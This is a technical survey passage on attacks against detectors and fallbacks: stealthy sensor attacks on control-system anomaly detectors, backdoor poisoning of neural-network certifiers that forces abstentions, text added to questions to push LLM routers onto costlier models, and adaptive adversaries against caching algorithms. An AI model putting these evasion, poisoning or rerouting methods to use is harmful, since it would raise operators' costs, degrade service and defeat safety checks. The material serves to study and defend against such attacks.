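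Even without an attack, noise occasionally pushes the result above α. If the noise is Gaussian, the result follows a chi-squared distribution, so the operator can choose a false-alarm rate and calculate α from it. For one sensor, a rate of 5% gives α=3.84, so the alarm sounds when a residual exceeds 1.96 standard deviations in either direction. A rate of 0.1% gives α=10.83, or 3.29 standard deviations.

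Suppose a water tank's level changes only when the controller adds or removes water. The estimator moves its estimate by a tenth of each residual, and without an attack the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 cm. The attacker controls the reported level and keeps every residual just below the threshold and in the same direction. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this moves the estimate another 0.196 cm away from the true level at each step.

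| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day, one reading a minute | Largest silent residual (cm) | Error in the estimate after 100 steps (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 1.96 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 14 | 2.58 | 25.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 3.29 | 32.9 |
| 0.01% | 1 a week | 3.89 | 38.9 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% increases the hidden error by 68%. Most operators would probably accept that, since 72 false alarms a day are too many to investigate. But even the most sensitive setting in the table allows an error of almost 20 cm in under two hours.

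The controlled process can affect the hidden error more than the threshold does. If the process is stable, with 5% of any deviation disappearing at each step, the hidden error levels off at about 3.9 cm with the 5% setting and 6.6 cm with the 0.1% setting. If deviations instead grow by 5% at each step, the error exceeds 5 metres after 100 steps at either setting. Hashemi and colleagues restrict their analysis to stable processes for this reason.

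These figures assume Gaussian noise. If the operator knows only the variance of the noise, a threshold based on the chi-squared distribution may produce far more false alarms than intended. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) show in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* that setting α to the number of sensors divided by the desired false-alarm rate keeps false alarms at or below that rate, whatever the shape of the noise. For one sensor and a rate of 5%, α is then 20, and the attacker can hide residuals of 4.47 standard deviations instead of 1.96. In the tank, that is an error of 44.7 cm after 100 steps, or more than 3 metres if the desired rate is 0.1%.

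### Silent attacks and attacks that copy the false alarms

The attack on the tank is what Hashemi and colleagues call a zero-alarm attack. The lack of alarms may itself reveal the attack. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of 100 readings in a row without an alarm is only 0.6%, so an operator who tracks the number of alarms might become suspicious. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 90%, so the lack of alarms looks normal.

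A hidden attack avoids this by raising alarms at the usual false-alarm rate. Since the test records only whether the result exceeded α, the residual behind each alarm can be any size. At a 5% rate, the attacker can raise five alarms in 100 readings. If those five residuals are 100 cm each and the rest stay just below the threshold, the error in the tank reaches 68.6 cm instead of 19.6 cm.

Hashemi and colleagues simulated both kinds of attack on a small system with two sensors and a 5% false-alarm rate, and compared how far each could push the system from its normal state. Attacks that raised alarms with results up to 2α could push it only slightly further than zero-alarm attacks. Attacks with alarm results of 10α or 100α could push it clearly further, and in theory the distance has no limit.

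This attack seems fairly easy to contain in the tank. A second alarm at 5 standard deviations would go off by chance only about once in 1.7 million readings. It would limit the error from the hidden attack to about 21 cm if the operators treated that alarm as urgent. Hashemi and colleagues likewise conclude that operators need a combination of detectors or a modified test, because a single threshold cannot limit this attacker.

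Both attacks require an attacker who can read and change every sensor signal and who knows the plant model, the estimator and the test. Hashemi and colleagues compare designing for such an attacker to designing a building for a 1,000-year earthquake. A plant that can withstand this attacker can also withstand weaker ones.

### Planning for the hidden error

Some systems have a safety margin for errors in the estimate, but the margin may be based on ordinary noise. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the margin would have to be under attack. The paper assumes that disturbances have a known maximum size, so the operator can set a threshold that never produces a false alarm.

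In their example, the estimation error cannot exceed 1.22 in ordinary operation, but an undetected attack raises the bound to 19.37. When the safety filter allowed for an error of only 1.22, the attacker drove the simulated system into an unsafe state, even though the disturbances were random rather than worst-case. With a margin of 19.37 the system stayed safe, but such a wide margin can make the controller much less effective.

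Lowering the threshold would solve only part of the problem. About 14.4 of the 19.37 comes from the residuals that the threshold allows. The other 5.0 arises because the attacker has replaced the real readings, so the estimator can no longer correct for disturbances. Even a threshold close to zero would leave a bound four times the ordinary one.

Stafström and colleagues simulated 1,000 randomly generated systems for 100 seconds each and found that they could often lower the threshold by a quarter without a significant rise in false alarms. This is because the false-alarm-free threshold is based on the worst possible disturbances, which random noise seldom produces. In the example above, lowering the threshold by a quarter would reduce the bound from 19.37 to about 15.8. Stafström and colleagues also propose choosing an estimator that gives less weight to the readings, which limits the damage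 from an attack but usually makes the estimate less accurate in ordinary operation.

Azzam and colleagues suggest warning operators before an attack can succeed, without trying to detect the attack itself. Their system continually calculates whether an attacker could drive the plant into an unsafe state without raising an alarm, and how close the plant may already be to such a state. A warning gives operators time to collect evidence or take precautions, but doesn't mean an attack is under way.

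### Cumulative tests

The chi-squared test checks each reading separately, so it cannot distinguish one large residual from a hundred in a row. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total, adding the squared residual divided by its normal variance at each step and subtracting a fixed allowance b. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold τ. With one sensor, the scaled squared residual averages 1 in ordinary operation, so b has to be larger than 1 or the total would keep growing even without an attack.

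If the tank's operator sets b=1.5, an attacker who keeps every residual at 1.22 cm, the square root of 1.5, never raises the running total. The attacker can also let the total rise gradually to the threshold τ. With τ=15, this allows residuals of 1.28 cm over 100 steps and a total error of 12.8 cm, compared with 19.6 or 32.9 cm under the two chi-squared settings. With τ=5, the error would be 12.4 cm. The operator can therefore raise τ to reduce false alarms without letting a patient attacker cause much more error.

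A short attack can do more damage under the cumulative test. At τ=15, a single residual can reach 4.06 cm without an alarm, more than either chi-squared setting allows. A plant would need both the cumulative and chi-squared tests if one bad reading could damage it.

Murguia and Ruths (2017) compare the two tests in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*. They tune both to a similar false-alarm rate to make the comparison fair, then derive an upper bound on the damage an undetected attacker can do under each. They find an advantage for the CUSUM, which uses past readings as well as the current one.

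Like other tests, CUSUM tests trade false alarms against missed attacks. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) compares a new test with a CUSUM designed to detect attacks as quickly as possible, and finds that raising the new test's threshold still leads to fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Designing the fastest possible CUSUM also requires knowing what readings look like under attack. Murguia and Ruths don't assume this knowledge, because an attacker can choose almost any pattern.

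A detector can also check whether the residuals look random. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) combines such a check with either test, so the attacker can no longer keep all the residuals on one side of zero. But an attacker who knows about the check can plan around it. If the check on the tank only counted positive and negative residuals, the attacker could alternate large positive ones with tiny negative ones. With the 5% chi-squared setting, the error after 100 steps would still be about 9.8 cm, half of what it would be without the check.

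### Choosing a threshold that the attacker will read

The operator can also choose the threshold assuming that the attacker will know it. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game in which the operator moves first. The attacker sees the threshold and starts the attack when it will do the most damage. The operator's loss is the cost of investigating false alarms plus the damage done before detection, and an algorithm finds the threshold that minimises this loss.

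Damage often depends on the time of day, so they also let the threshold vary. Suppose an attack on a water network does 10 units of damage an hour during six consecutive peak hours and 1 unit an hour otherwise, and each false alarm counts as 5 units of damage. A sensitive threshold stops an attack after two hours but has a 20% chance of a false alarm each hour. A relaxed threshold takes five hours but has a 2% chance of a false alarm each hour.

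| Threshold | Daily cost of false alarms | Damage from the worst attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sensitive | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Always relaxed | 2.4 | 50 | 52.4 |
| Sensitive at peak hours only | 7.8 | 20 | 27.8 |

The attacker knows the schedule but gains nothing from it, because an off-peak attack does little damage and the sensitive threshold catches any attack that continues into peak hours. The varying threshold gives the lowest total loss as long as each of its two daily changes adds less than 8.1. Ghafouri and colleagues also found, in simulations of a water-distribution network, that varying thresholds gave lower losses than the best fixed threshold.

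Their model assumes that the test detects every attack after some delay, which doesn't hold for an attacker who stays below the threshold. The damage such an attacker does depends on what the threshold permits. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists several methods for choosing thresholds in this setting, including some based on game theory.

### Randomised thresholds

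If the operator draws the threshold at random, the attacker can know every possible value without knowing which one is in use. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, calculate the best probabilities for the draw in a simulated system of four connected water tanks. The system takes a reading every half-second, and the operator chooses among six thresholds whose average times between false alarms range from 10 to 1,000,000 readings.

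Damage is the square of the change in water level, and the most damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm is proportional to the threshold. An attack designed for a high threshold does more damage, but a lower threshold would detect it. The table scales damage so that the amount possible at 100 readings equals 1. It uses the probabilities that Umsonst and colleagues found for an attacker with a single known goal.

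| Average time between false alarms | Damage from an undetected attack | Probability of using this threshold | Chance that the attack stays undetected | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readings (5 seconds) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 (50 seconds) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 (8 minutes) | 1.5 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 10,000 (83 minutes) | 2 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 100,000 (14 hours) | 2.5 | 1/15 | 2/5 | 1 |
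| 1,000,000 (6 days) | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first two columns show the trade-off for a fixed threshold. Making false alarms 10,000 times rarer, from one every 50 seconds to one every six days, triples the possible damage. Because the damage is a squared quantity, the change in water level grows by only about 73%.

With the randomised threshold, every attack designed for 100 readings or more has an expected damage of 1. Even an attacker who knows all the probabilities cannot do more expected damage than this. A fixed threshold at 100 readings would give the same limit but nearly three times as many false alarms as the randomised one, which averages one every 285 readings. A fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate as the randomised one would allow damage of about 1.23, so randomising reduces the expected damage by nearly a fifth.

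That is a modest gain, and it depends on the assumption that a detected attacker achieves nothing, which Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge mostly favours the defender. If detection prevented only half the damage, an attack designed for the highest threshold would do expected damage of 2 instead of 1. Randomising also limits only the average damage. One time in three, an attack designed for the highest threshold goes undetected and does three times as much damage as a fixed threshold at 100 readings would allow.

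The model also assumes that each attack ends before the operator draws a new threshold, and that the sensor data don't reveal which threshold is in use. Operators may not want to change thresholds often, because each change means reconfiguring the system.

Recent work on power grids randomises other parts of the defence. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) replaces a single neural-network detector with a changing pool of them, because an attacker can learn how a fixed detector behaves by probing it repeatedly. Ding and Rahman (2026), in *ROAM*, keep changing which sensor identity belongs to which device. On three standard test grids, fewer than 3% of attacks went unnoticed. They also trained an attacker that could observe the defender's configuration and adapt to it, and fewer than 2.6% of its attacks went unnoticed. This result is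 encouraging, but it comes from one trained attacker and does not bound what a better one could do.

Repeated use may weaken such defences. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) warns that even an attacker with partial or delayed knowledge of each configuration could learn the defence from a series of deployments. The randomised threshold for the water tanks is less vulnerable because each draw is independent and the calculation already assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities. It would lose its advantage if the attacker knew the current threshold before choosing the size of the attack.

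## Triggering the fallback on purpose

An attacker who stays below the switching threshold keeps the system following a bad prediction. If the fallback is slow, resource-intensive or short of capacity, the attacker may do more harm by crossing the threshold as often as possible. Lowering the threshold limits the damage from errors that stay below it, but makes the fallback easier to trigger on purpose.

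The safety proof still holds during the attack. The system uses its fallback when a prediction is doubtful, as its designers intended, and every answer may be correct. The harm is a higher bill or a longer queue, which makes this an availability attack.

### A fallback with limited capacity

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second. A fast model answers 97% of them and sends the other 3%, or 30 a second, to a fallback that can serve 100 a second. An attacker who controls a tenth of the traffic makes all of those requests trigger the fallback. The attacker's 100 requests a second join 27 from the remaining traffic, for a load of 127. The queue grows by 27 a second, and after a minute 1,620 requests are waiting. A new request to the fallback would then wait about 16 seconds.

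| Attacker's share of traffic | Load on the fallback (requests a second) | Requests waiting after a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Almost none |
| 5% | 78.5 | Almost none |
| 10% | 127 | 1,620 |
| 25% | 272.5 | 10,350 |
| 50% | 515 | 24,900 |

Total traffic is 1,000 requests a second in every row, so a monitor that only counts requests would show nothing unusual.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the attacker's share of traffic at which the queue starts to grow. The share is (c−q)/(a−q), where c is the fraction of all traffic the fallback can serve, q is the probability that an ordinary request triggers the fallback, and a is the probability that an attacker's request does. Here it is 0.07/0.97, or about 7.2%. An attacker whose requests trigger the fallback half the time would need about 15% of the traffic.

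Each of the attacker's requests puts as much load on the fallback as 33 ordinary ones, because only 3% of ordinary requests go there. This multiplier is largest in systems that rarely need the fallback, and their operators have probably bought the least capacity for it.

### Neural-network certifiers

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies this problem in systems that check a neural network's answers. A small change to an image can change the network's answer, and a certifier tries to prove that no such change exists for a particular image. For all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, it calculates lower and upper limits on the network's score for each label. If the lower limit for the chosen label is above the upper limit for every other label, the system certifies the answer. Otherwise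 it abstains and passes the image to a fallback, such as a human or a simpler model.

The tested certifiers sometimes fail to find a proof that exists, but they never certify an answer that a small change to the input could alter. The attack makes certificates rare without breaking this guarantee.

Lorenz and colleagues consider two levels of access. An attacker with direct access trains the network, for example as a supplier, and delivers it with a hidden weakness. An attacker with indirect access can only add examples to the training data. In both cases, the network behaves normally until an image carries a particular mark (the trigger), and then the certifier usually fails. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that a sticker on a traffic sign could force drivers of self-driving cars to take over, or that a harmless-looking piece of code could send large numbers of apps to an app store's human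 reviewers.

The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), with a certifier called auto_LiRPA. The table shows the effect of adding 1% poisoned examples to the training data. Adversarial training includes deliberately altered images, and provable training directly rewards the network for answers that a certifier can prove stable.

| Images | Training | Certified without attack | Certified after poisoning, images with the trigger |
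|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε=0.02 | Ordinary | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Digits, ε=0.02 | Adversarial | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Digits, ε=0.02 | Provable | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Signs, ε=0.005 | Ordinary | 47.3% | 13.1% |
| Signs, ε=0.005 | Adversarial | 63.1% | 17.5% |
| Signs, ε=0.005 | Provable | 83.0% | 40.8% |

A second certifier, DeepPoly, gave almost the same results for the poisoned digit networks. On images without the trigger, poisoning lowered the share certified by at most about 8 percentage points, so ordinary testing might not reveal the poisoning.

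The paper's headline result is that poisoning 1% of the data can cut certified robustness, the share of answers with a certificate, by up to 95 percentage points. But in the detailed results, the 95-point drop comes from the direct attack, in which the attacker controls the training. The largest drop from poisoned data alone was about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%, in a separate run on digits. The difference hardly matters to the operator of the fallback, since both attacks send nearly every image with the trigger there.

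Provable training resisted the attack when ε was large. At ε=0.05, 93.6% of the triggered digits still received certificates. But the network's accuracy on triggered digits averaged 8.8% across the values of ε, so most of these certified answers were wrong. The certificates were valid because small changes to the digits could not alter the answers, and certified answers did not trigger the fallback.

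Existing defences against hidden triggers did little. Two detection methods found nothing, apparently because they look for triggers that push images towards a particular wrong label. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6% to 38%, compared with 90.8% for normal digits.

Lorenz and colleagues calculate the average cost per input as the model's cost plus the abstention rate times the fallback's cost. They estimate that a human takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input. If the model's cost is 1 unit and the fallback's is 1,000, the average cost is 31 units at a 3% abstention rate and 128 at the 12.7% rate in the capacity example, about four times as much, not counting any waiting time.

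These were small networks. On a larger traffic-sign network, the certifier could certify only 20% of answers at ε=0.005 even without an attack, so a fallback would already have had to handle most inputs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), uses the certifier study as a warning that a safety fallback can become a target. Most of the newer measurements in the survey concern systems that choose how much computation to spend on each input, often based on a confidence score.

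### Forcing the costlier path

The GateDrain experiments by Gu and colleagues use EdgeBoost, an image classifier split between a small model on a device and a larger one in the cloud. If the small model's two highest probabilities are less than 0.72 apart, the device sends the image to the cloud, so the larger model acts as the fallback. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

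The cloud model takes 27.4 milliseconds per image, so it can serve about 36.5 a second. Gu and colleagues simulated its queue with 50 requests a second, half of them from the attacker. The attack raised the cloud load from 23 requests a second to the limit of about 36.5. The 99th-percentile response time for other users' cloud requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, although the attack only about doubled the cloud work in each of the attacker's requests. Delays levelled off near 1,750 milliseconds when the attacker controlled more of the traffic, because the queue held at most 64 requests and the system turned the rest away. With other arrival patterns, the increase ranged from 2.3 to 12.8 times, mainly because normal delays differed.

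Gu and colleagues tried twelve methods of cleaning the images first, but an attacker who accounted for them still sent at least 99.8% of images to the cloud. An attacker who can choose which images to submit may not need to alter them, since 46% of ordinary images already go there.

Early-exit networks save time by stopping as soon as an intermediate layer's prediction has high enough confidence. DeepSloth, an older attack described in the survey by Gu and colleagues, targeted networks whose early layers ran on a device and the rest in the cloud. It sent at least 96% of images to the cloud and raised average latency to about 11 milliseconds on two image datasets. This was 22 times the normal latency on one dataset but only 1.5 times on the other, because fewer of its images exited early without the attack.

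Language-model services can have the same weakness. A router sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger, more expensive model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) tested commercial routers by adding text to 72 open-ended questions to make the questions look harder. The added text raised the bill by a factor of 1.7 on Unify. On OpenRouter, only 9 of the 40 texts worked, but those raised the bill more than eightfold. NotDiamond was more resistant. It already sent 82% of the unaltered questions to the strong model, and the added text redirected at most 21% of the rest.

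Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*RerouteGuard*, 2026) set four open-source routers to send half of a set of school maths questions to the strong model. An attacker who could see the routers' scores raised this share to between 93% and 99.6%, which nearly doubled the cost. The proportion of correct answers also rose, from 33–38% to 55–58%, so users have a selfish reason to attack: they get the better model at the operator's expense. In the GateDrain experiments, by contrast, altering the images also reduced the larger model's accuracy on them, from 90.6% to 82.4%.

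The added text can be hard to detect when the attacker plans around the detector. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, a filter for unnatural wording caught 97% of the altered questions on one router while wrongly flagging 3% of ordinary ones. At the same setting, it caught none once the attacker chose more natural wording. Zhang and colleagues' detector caught over 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary questions, but it may also do worse against an attacker who plans around it.

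The largest increases come from pipelines in which one model's output determines which other models run. In *AESOP* (2026), an attacker with full knowledge of such a pipeline raised its latency by up to 419 times, and one with partial knowledge by up to 17 times. Limits on buffers and confidence thresholds did not prevent the harm. The operator had to either let throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or lose 96.7% of the data.

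### A fallback sized for full load

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the whole load. In the capacity example, it would have to serve 1,000 requests a second instead of 100. The fast model would then still reduce running costs, but it would no longer reduce the capacity the fallback needs. This may be acceptable if the fallback is software on rented servers that the operator can add quickly, but it is hardly acceptable if the fallback is a team of human reviewers.

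The operator can spend less by planning only for the largest share of traffic an attacker could plausibly control. If that share is a quarter, the fallback would need to serve about 273 requests a second. The operator still has to decide whether, if the estimate is too low, the system will make requests wait or return the fast model's doubtful answer. If an app store makes apps wait, the attack delays everyone's updates. If it publishes them without review, an attacker can flood the reviewers and then submit malware.

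If the system returns the doubtful answer, its robustness proof also no longer applies, because the proof assumes that the fallback is available whenever the fallback rule requires it.

### Limits per user

Suppose the 1,000 requests a second come from 1,000 users, each sending one a second, and 100 of them are attackers. An ordinary user needs the fallback 1.8 times a minute on average. If the operator allows each user four uses a minute, the attackers can add at most 6.7 requests a second to the fallback, and its total load stays below 34 requests a second. An ordinary user would exceed the limit in about 3% of minutes. But an attacker with 1,100 accounts can still fill the fallback by sending four triggering requests a minute from each.

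Gu and colleagues tested this kind of limit in their simulated cloud queue. The attackers sent the same number of requests to the cloud from either 25 or 250 identities, none of them logged in. The times below are 99th-percentile response times for requests the cloud accepted.

| Defence | Logged-in users, 25 attacking identities (ms) | Logged-in users, 250 identities (ms) | All honest users, 250 identities (ms) | Honest anonymous requests refused, 250 identities |
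|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,736 | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Limit per identity | 252 | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
| Priority for logged-in users | 77 | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| Limit, priority and reserved queue space | 75 | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| All of these and a cap on total anonymous use | 72 | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

The per-identity limit worked well against 25 identities but was almost useless against 250. Giving logged-in users priority protected them in both cases but made anonymous users wait much longer. Only the overall cap shortened the queue for everyone it admitted, and it did so by refusing more than half of the honest anonymous requests.

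In this system a refused request still gets the small model's answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that the cap lowers accuracy across all honest requests from 89.7% to 85.5%. That loss seems acceptable for labelling photographs, but not for a certifier, where a refused request would get an answer that the system had failed to verify. The protection for logged-in users also depends on attackers being unable to log in.

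### Pricing the fallback into the guarantee

The theorem could count the resources the fallback uses from the start. Zhao and colleagues note that guarantees usually don't cover effects on other components. The effect on a queue shared by many users is one example.

Including the fallback's cost in the bound is easy but may not help much. Suppose the fast model costs 1 unit per request, the fallback costs 1,000, and 3% of requests normally go to the fallback. The average cost is then 31 units per request. An attack that makes every request trigger the fallback raises this to 1,001, about 32 times the normal cost. It doesn't violate a bound relative to a system that always uses the fallback, and that bound would look excellent because 1,001 is only 0.1% more than that system's cost.

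A proven limit on how often an attacker can trigger the fallback would be more useful, and Lorenz and colleagues call for such guarantees. In the capacity example, if a proof showed that at most half of the attacker's requests could trigger the fallback, the load would be at most 77 requests a second, which the existing fallback could handle.

Some algorithms already limit how many times the fallback can be triggered. The rule for choosing k candidates switches to the fallback at most once, and its guarantee accounts for the loss from a single flagged error. A rule that returns to the prediction after each switch needs a separate limit on repeated triggering.

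### When triggering does little harm

Triggering the fallback is harmless if the fallback can handle all the traffic, takes about as long as the prediction-based method and gives answers that are about as good. The caching algorithm Predictive Marker comes close to meeting these conditions, because picking a random page to evict is no slower than picking one by forecast and needs no extra machine. The employer with 10,000 posts is also fairly safe from deliberate triggering, because an attacker who can alter every prediction does more damage by staying below the threshold than by triggering the switch.

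A slower fallback can be harmless too if the system has time to spare. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives a formula for one request passing through a series of stages. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it take A times as long, the total time grows by a factor of 1+f(A−1). A tenfold slowdown in a stage that takes 10% of the time makes the whole response 1.9 times as long, which still meets a deadline set at twice the normal time. If the stage takes half the time, the same slowdown makes the response 5.5 times as long and it misses the deadline.

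This formula leaves out the time a request spends waiting behind others, so the operator also needs spare capacity. The cloud model in the GateDrain experiments reached its limit with 50 requests a second, half of them from the attacker. With 20 requests a second in total, it would run at about 55% of capacity even if every image went to the cloud.

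## Randomised fallbacks and attackers who watch the system

Predictive Marker falls back on random evictions, and its robustness bound holds on average over those random choices. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who sees which page has just left the cache and requests it next.

### Why watching matters only for randomised algorithms

An oblivious attacker fixes all moves in advance, without seeing the algorithm's random choices. An adaptive attacker chooses each move after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Against a deterministic algorithm, both kinds can do equal damage, because an attacker who has read the code can work out every response beforehand. The code of a randomised algorithm shows only the probability of each response, so an attacker who also sees the actual responses knows more than one who has only read the code.

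In ski rental with B=100, the expected ratio of about 1.58 for a random purchase day assumes that nobody can change the season's length after the skier draws the day. Suppose an attacker can end the season at will, for example by cancelling a cloud workload, and does so on the day the skier buys. The average purchase day is about 59, so the skier pays 158 on average against an average optimum of 59. The ratio is about 2.7, worse than the deterministic plan's 1.99.

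The general result comes from *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994), which showed that randomness brings no advantage against the strongest kind of adaptive attacker, where the algorithm is compared with the best solution in hindsight. If a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio against this attacker, some deterministic algorithm achieves it too.

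For caching, the best competitive ratio a deterministic algorithm can achieve is k, the number of pages the cache holds, and an adaptive attacker can force this ratio on any algorithm. Take a 16-page cache and an attacker who uses only 17 pages. One of the 17 is always missing from the cache, and the attacker requests that one each time, so every request misses, whatever the eviction rule. The optimal policy would miss at most once in every 16 requests.

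Against an oblivious attacker, the best possible randomised ratio is H_k, which is about 3.4 for 16 pages and 7.5 for 1,024.

### Guard: random evictions after a detected error

Protecting every requested page from eviction, as Marker and most of its relatives do, limits the damage from bad predictions but also blocks some evictions that good predictions would justify. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency*, propose protecting a page only after a sign of error. Their method, Guard, is an extra layer around an existing prediction-following algorithm, and it works in phases:

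1. At the start of a phase, Guard lists every page in the cache as old and lifts all protection.
2. An old page leaves the list when a request for it arrives or when Guard evicts it. Once the list is empty, the next miss starts a new phase.
3. On an ordinary miss, the prediction chooses which unprotected page to evict.
4. If the requested page is one that Guard evicted earlier in the same phase, Guard evicts a random page from the list instead. It also protects the returning page until the next phase.

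When an evicted page is requested again, that is a sign of error, because some old page has stayed in the cache unrequested since the phase began, and evicting that page instead would have avoided the miss. An optimal policy never makes this mistake, so with perfect predictions Guard never overrides the prediction, and its consistency is 1. The check adds only constant work per request.

Suppose a phase starts with pages *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in a four-page cache. A request for *e* arrives, and a false prediction evicts *a*. When *a* is requested again, Guard protects it and evicts one of *b*, *c* and *d* at random. If it evicts *b* and *b* is requested next, Guard protects *b* and evicts *c* or *d* at random. The false prediction determined only the first of these evictions.

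The robustness proof bounds the length of such chains. Suppose x old pages are still on the list when Guard evicts one at random. If the order of future requests is already fixed, the evicted page is equally likely to be the first of the x to return, the last, or any in between. The later it returns, the fewer pages are left to continue the chain. The expected number of random evictions from this point is at most H_x, which grows logarithmically in x. Including the first eviction, which was based on the prediction, a chain has an expected length of at most H_{k−1}+1.

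The number of chains in a phase is at most the number of new pages, meaning pages requested during the phase that were not in the cache when it began. The optimal policy also misses on these pages, except any it already holds. It can hold some of them only if it lacks other pages that Guard holds, and it incurred misses for that difference in the previous phase. On average, it incurs at least half a miss per new page. Dividing Guard's expected misses by the optimal policy's gives a ratio of at most 2H_{k−1}+2, which Chen and colleagues round up to 2H_k+2 for their headline result.

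This is about 8.8 for a 16-page cache and 17 for a 1,024-page cache. An attacker who sees the cache and always requests the missing page can force ratios of 16 and 1,024. Seeing the cache therefore raises the worst-case ratio by a factor of about 2 for the small cache and about 60 for the large one.

The difference comes from the length of each chain. In a 100-page cache, a chain has an expected length of at most 6.2 evictions if the requests are fixed in advance. An attacker who sees each random eviction can request the evicted page immediately and keep the chain going through all 100 old pages.

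Guard still limits the damage in that case because it never evicts the same page twice in a phase. A phase with c new pages therefore has at most k+c evictions. Since the optimal algorithm makes at least c/2 evictions per phase on average, the ratio cannot exceed 2k+2 on any run, whatever the attacker sees. For 16 pages this bound is 34, about twice the ratio the attacker can certainly force.

### A budget for following predictions

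Guard's bound is about twice the best possible for large caches. In *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same group reduces the bound to H_k plus a constant by limiting how often the algorithm may follow a prediction.

A relative prediction budget limits how often an algorithm can depart from its classical baseline to follow a prediction. Each departure uses one unit of the budget. Many earlier algorithms fit this description and differ mainly in how they gain units. Predictive Marker in effect gains H_k units for each new page in a phase, and this generous allowance leads to its bound of 4H_k. LMarker, an algorithm from 2020, gains only one unit per new page. Its bound is 2H_k+4, but it ignores many predictions that would have helped.

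The baseline in the new algorithm is OnlineMin, a randomised method that achieves H_k exactly. It uses the requests so far to track every set of pages an optimal policy might now hold. Some pages belong to all of these sets, some to only a few and the rest to none.

A request for a page in none of the sets causes a miss that even the optimal policy cannot avoid. The new algorithm follows the prediction at every such miss and resets its budget to a small constant, such as 1. At any other miss, it uses one unit of the budget to follow the prediction if a unit remains. Otherwise, it uses OnlineMin's rule, which evicts pages according to random priorities.

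The algorithm can also earn a unit by going long enough without a miss. Just after an unavoidable miss in a 100-page cache, OnlineMin can identify only one page that an optimal policy must hold, and the other 99 places are uncertain. Each request for an uncertain page settles one place. If the algorithm has no further miss until at most 35 places are uncertain, it earns a unit at the next miss. OnlineMin's expected number of misses by then is at least one, so the algorithm has avoided enough misses to make up for one bad prediction.

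An attacker can't build up the budget with good predictions and then use it all on bad ones. The algorithm gains each unit at a miss and uses it at that same miss, so the budget never exceeds its reset value.

False predictions can therefore waste the reset amount after each unavoidable miss, plus units already covered by the misses OnlineMin would have had. With a reset value of 1, the steps of the proof seem to give a bound of H_k+2, or about 5.4 for a cache of 16 pages and 9.5 for 1,024. According to Chen and colleagues, no algorithm can use predictions and achieve exactly H_k, because it would have to copy the classical baseline at every step.

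### Predictions that react to random choices

An attacker might be unable to choose the requests but still able to change the predictions while watching the cache. A proof for fixed requests covers this attacker only if it also holds when the predictions depend on the algorithm's earlier random choices.

Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) explicitly allow the attacker to see all earlier evictions before choosing the next piece of advice, although the requests stay fixed. Their method decides at random whether to follow each piece of advice. In caching, it evicts the recommended page with probability 1−λ, provided Marker's rules permit it, and otherwise evicts a random unmarked page. (Their own trust parameter is the probability of following the advice.)

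The consistency is at most 2/(1−λ) and the robustness at most 2H_k/λ, or 4 and 4H_k at λ=1/2. False advice can lengthen a chain by making the algorithm evict the page that will return soonest. But each eviction is random with probability λ, whatever the attacker has seen, so the chain grows by a factor of at most 1/λ on average.

The theorem also covers an attacker who controls only some of the advice. If each piece of advice is bad with probability 10%, independently of the others, the bound at λ=1/2 is about 4.4, compared with 30 for a 1,024-page cache when all the advice is bad. As with ε-accurate advice, the bound of 4.4 does not apply to an attacker who can choose which 10% to corrupt.

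Guard's proof bounds the expected number of cache misses for a fixed request sequence, and Chen and colleagues do not discuss predictions that react to the evictions. But the argument about chains still seems to hold for such predictions, because each random eviction is a fresh draw and the predictions can't change the order in which pages return.

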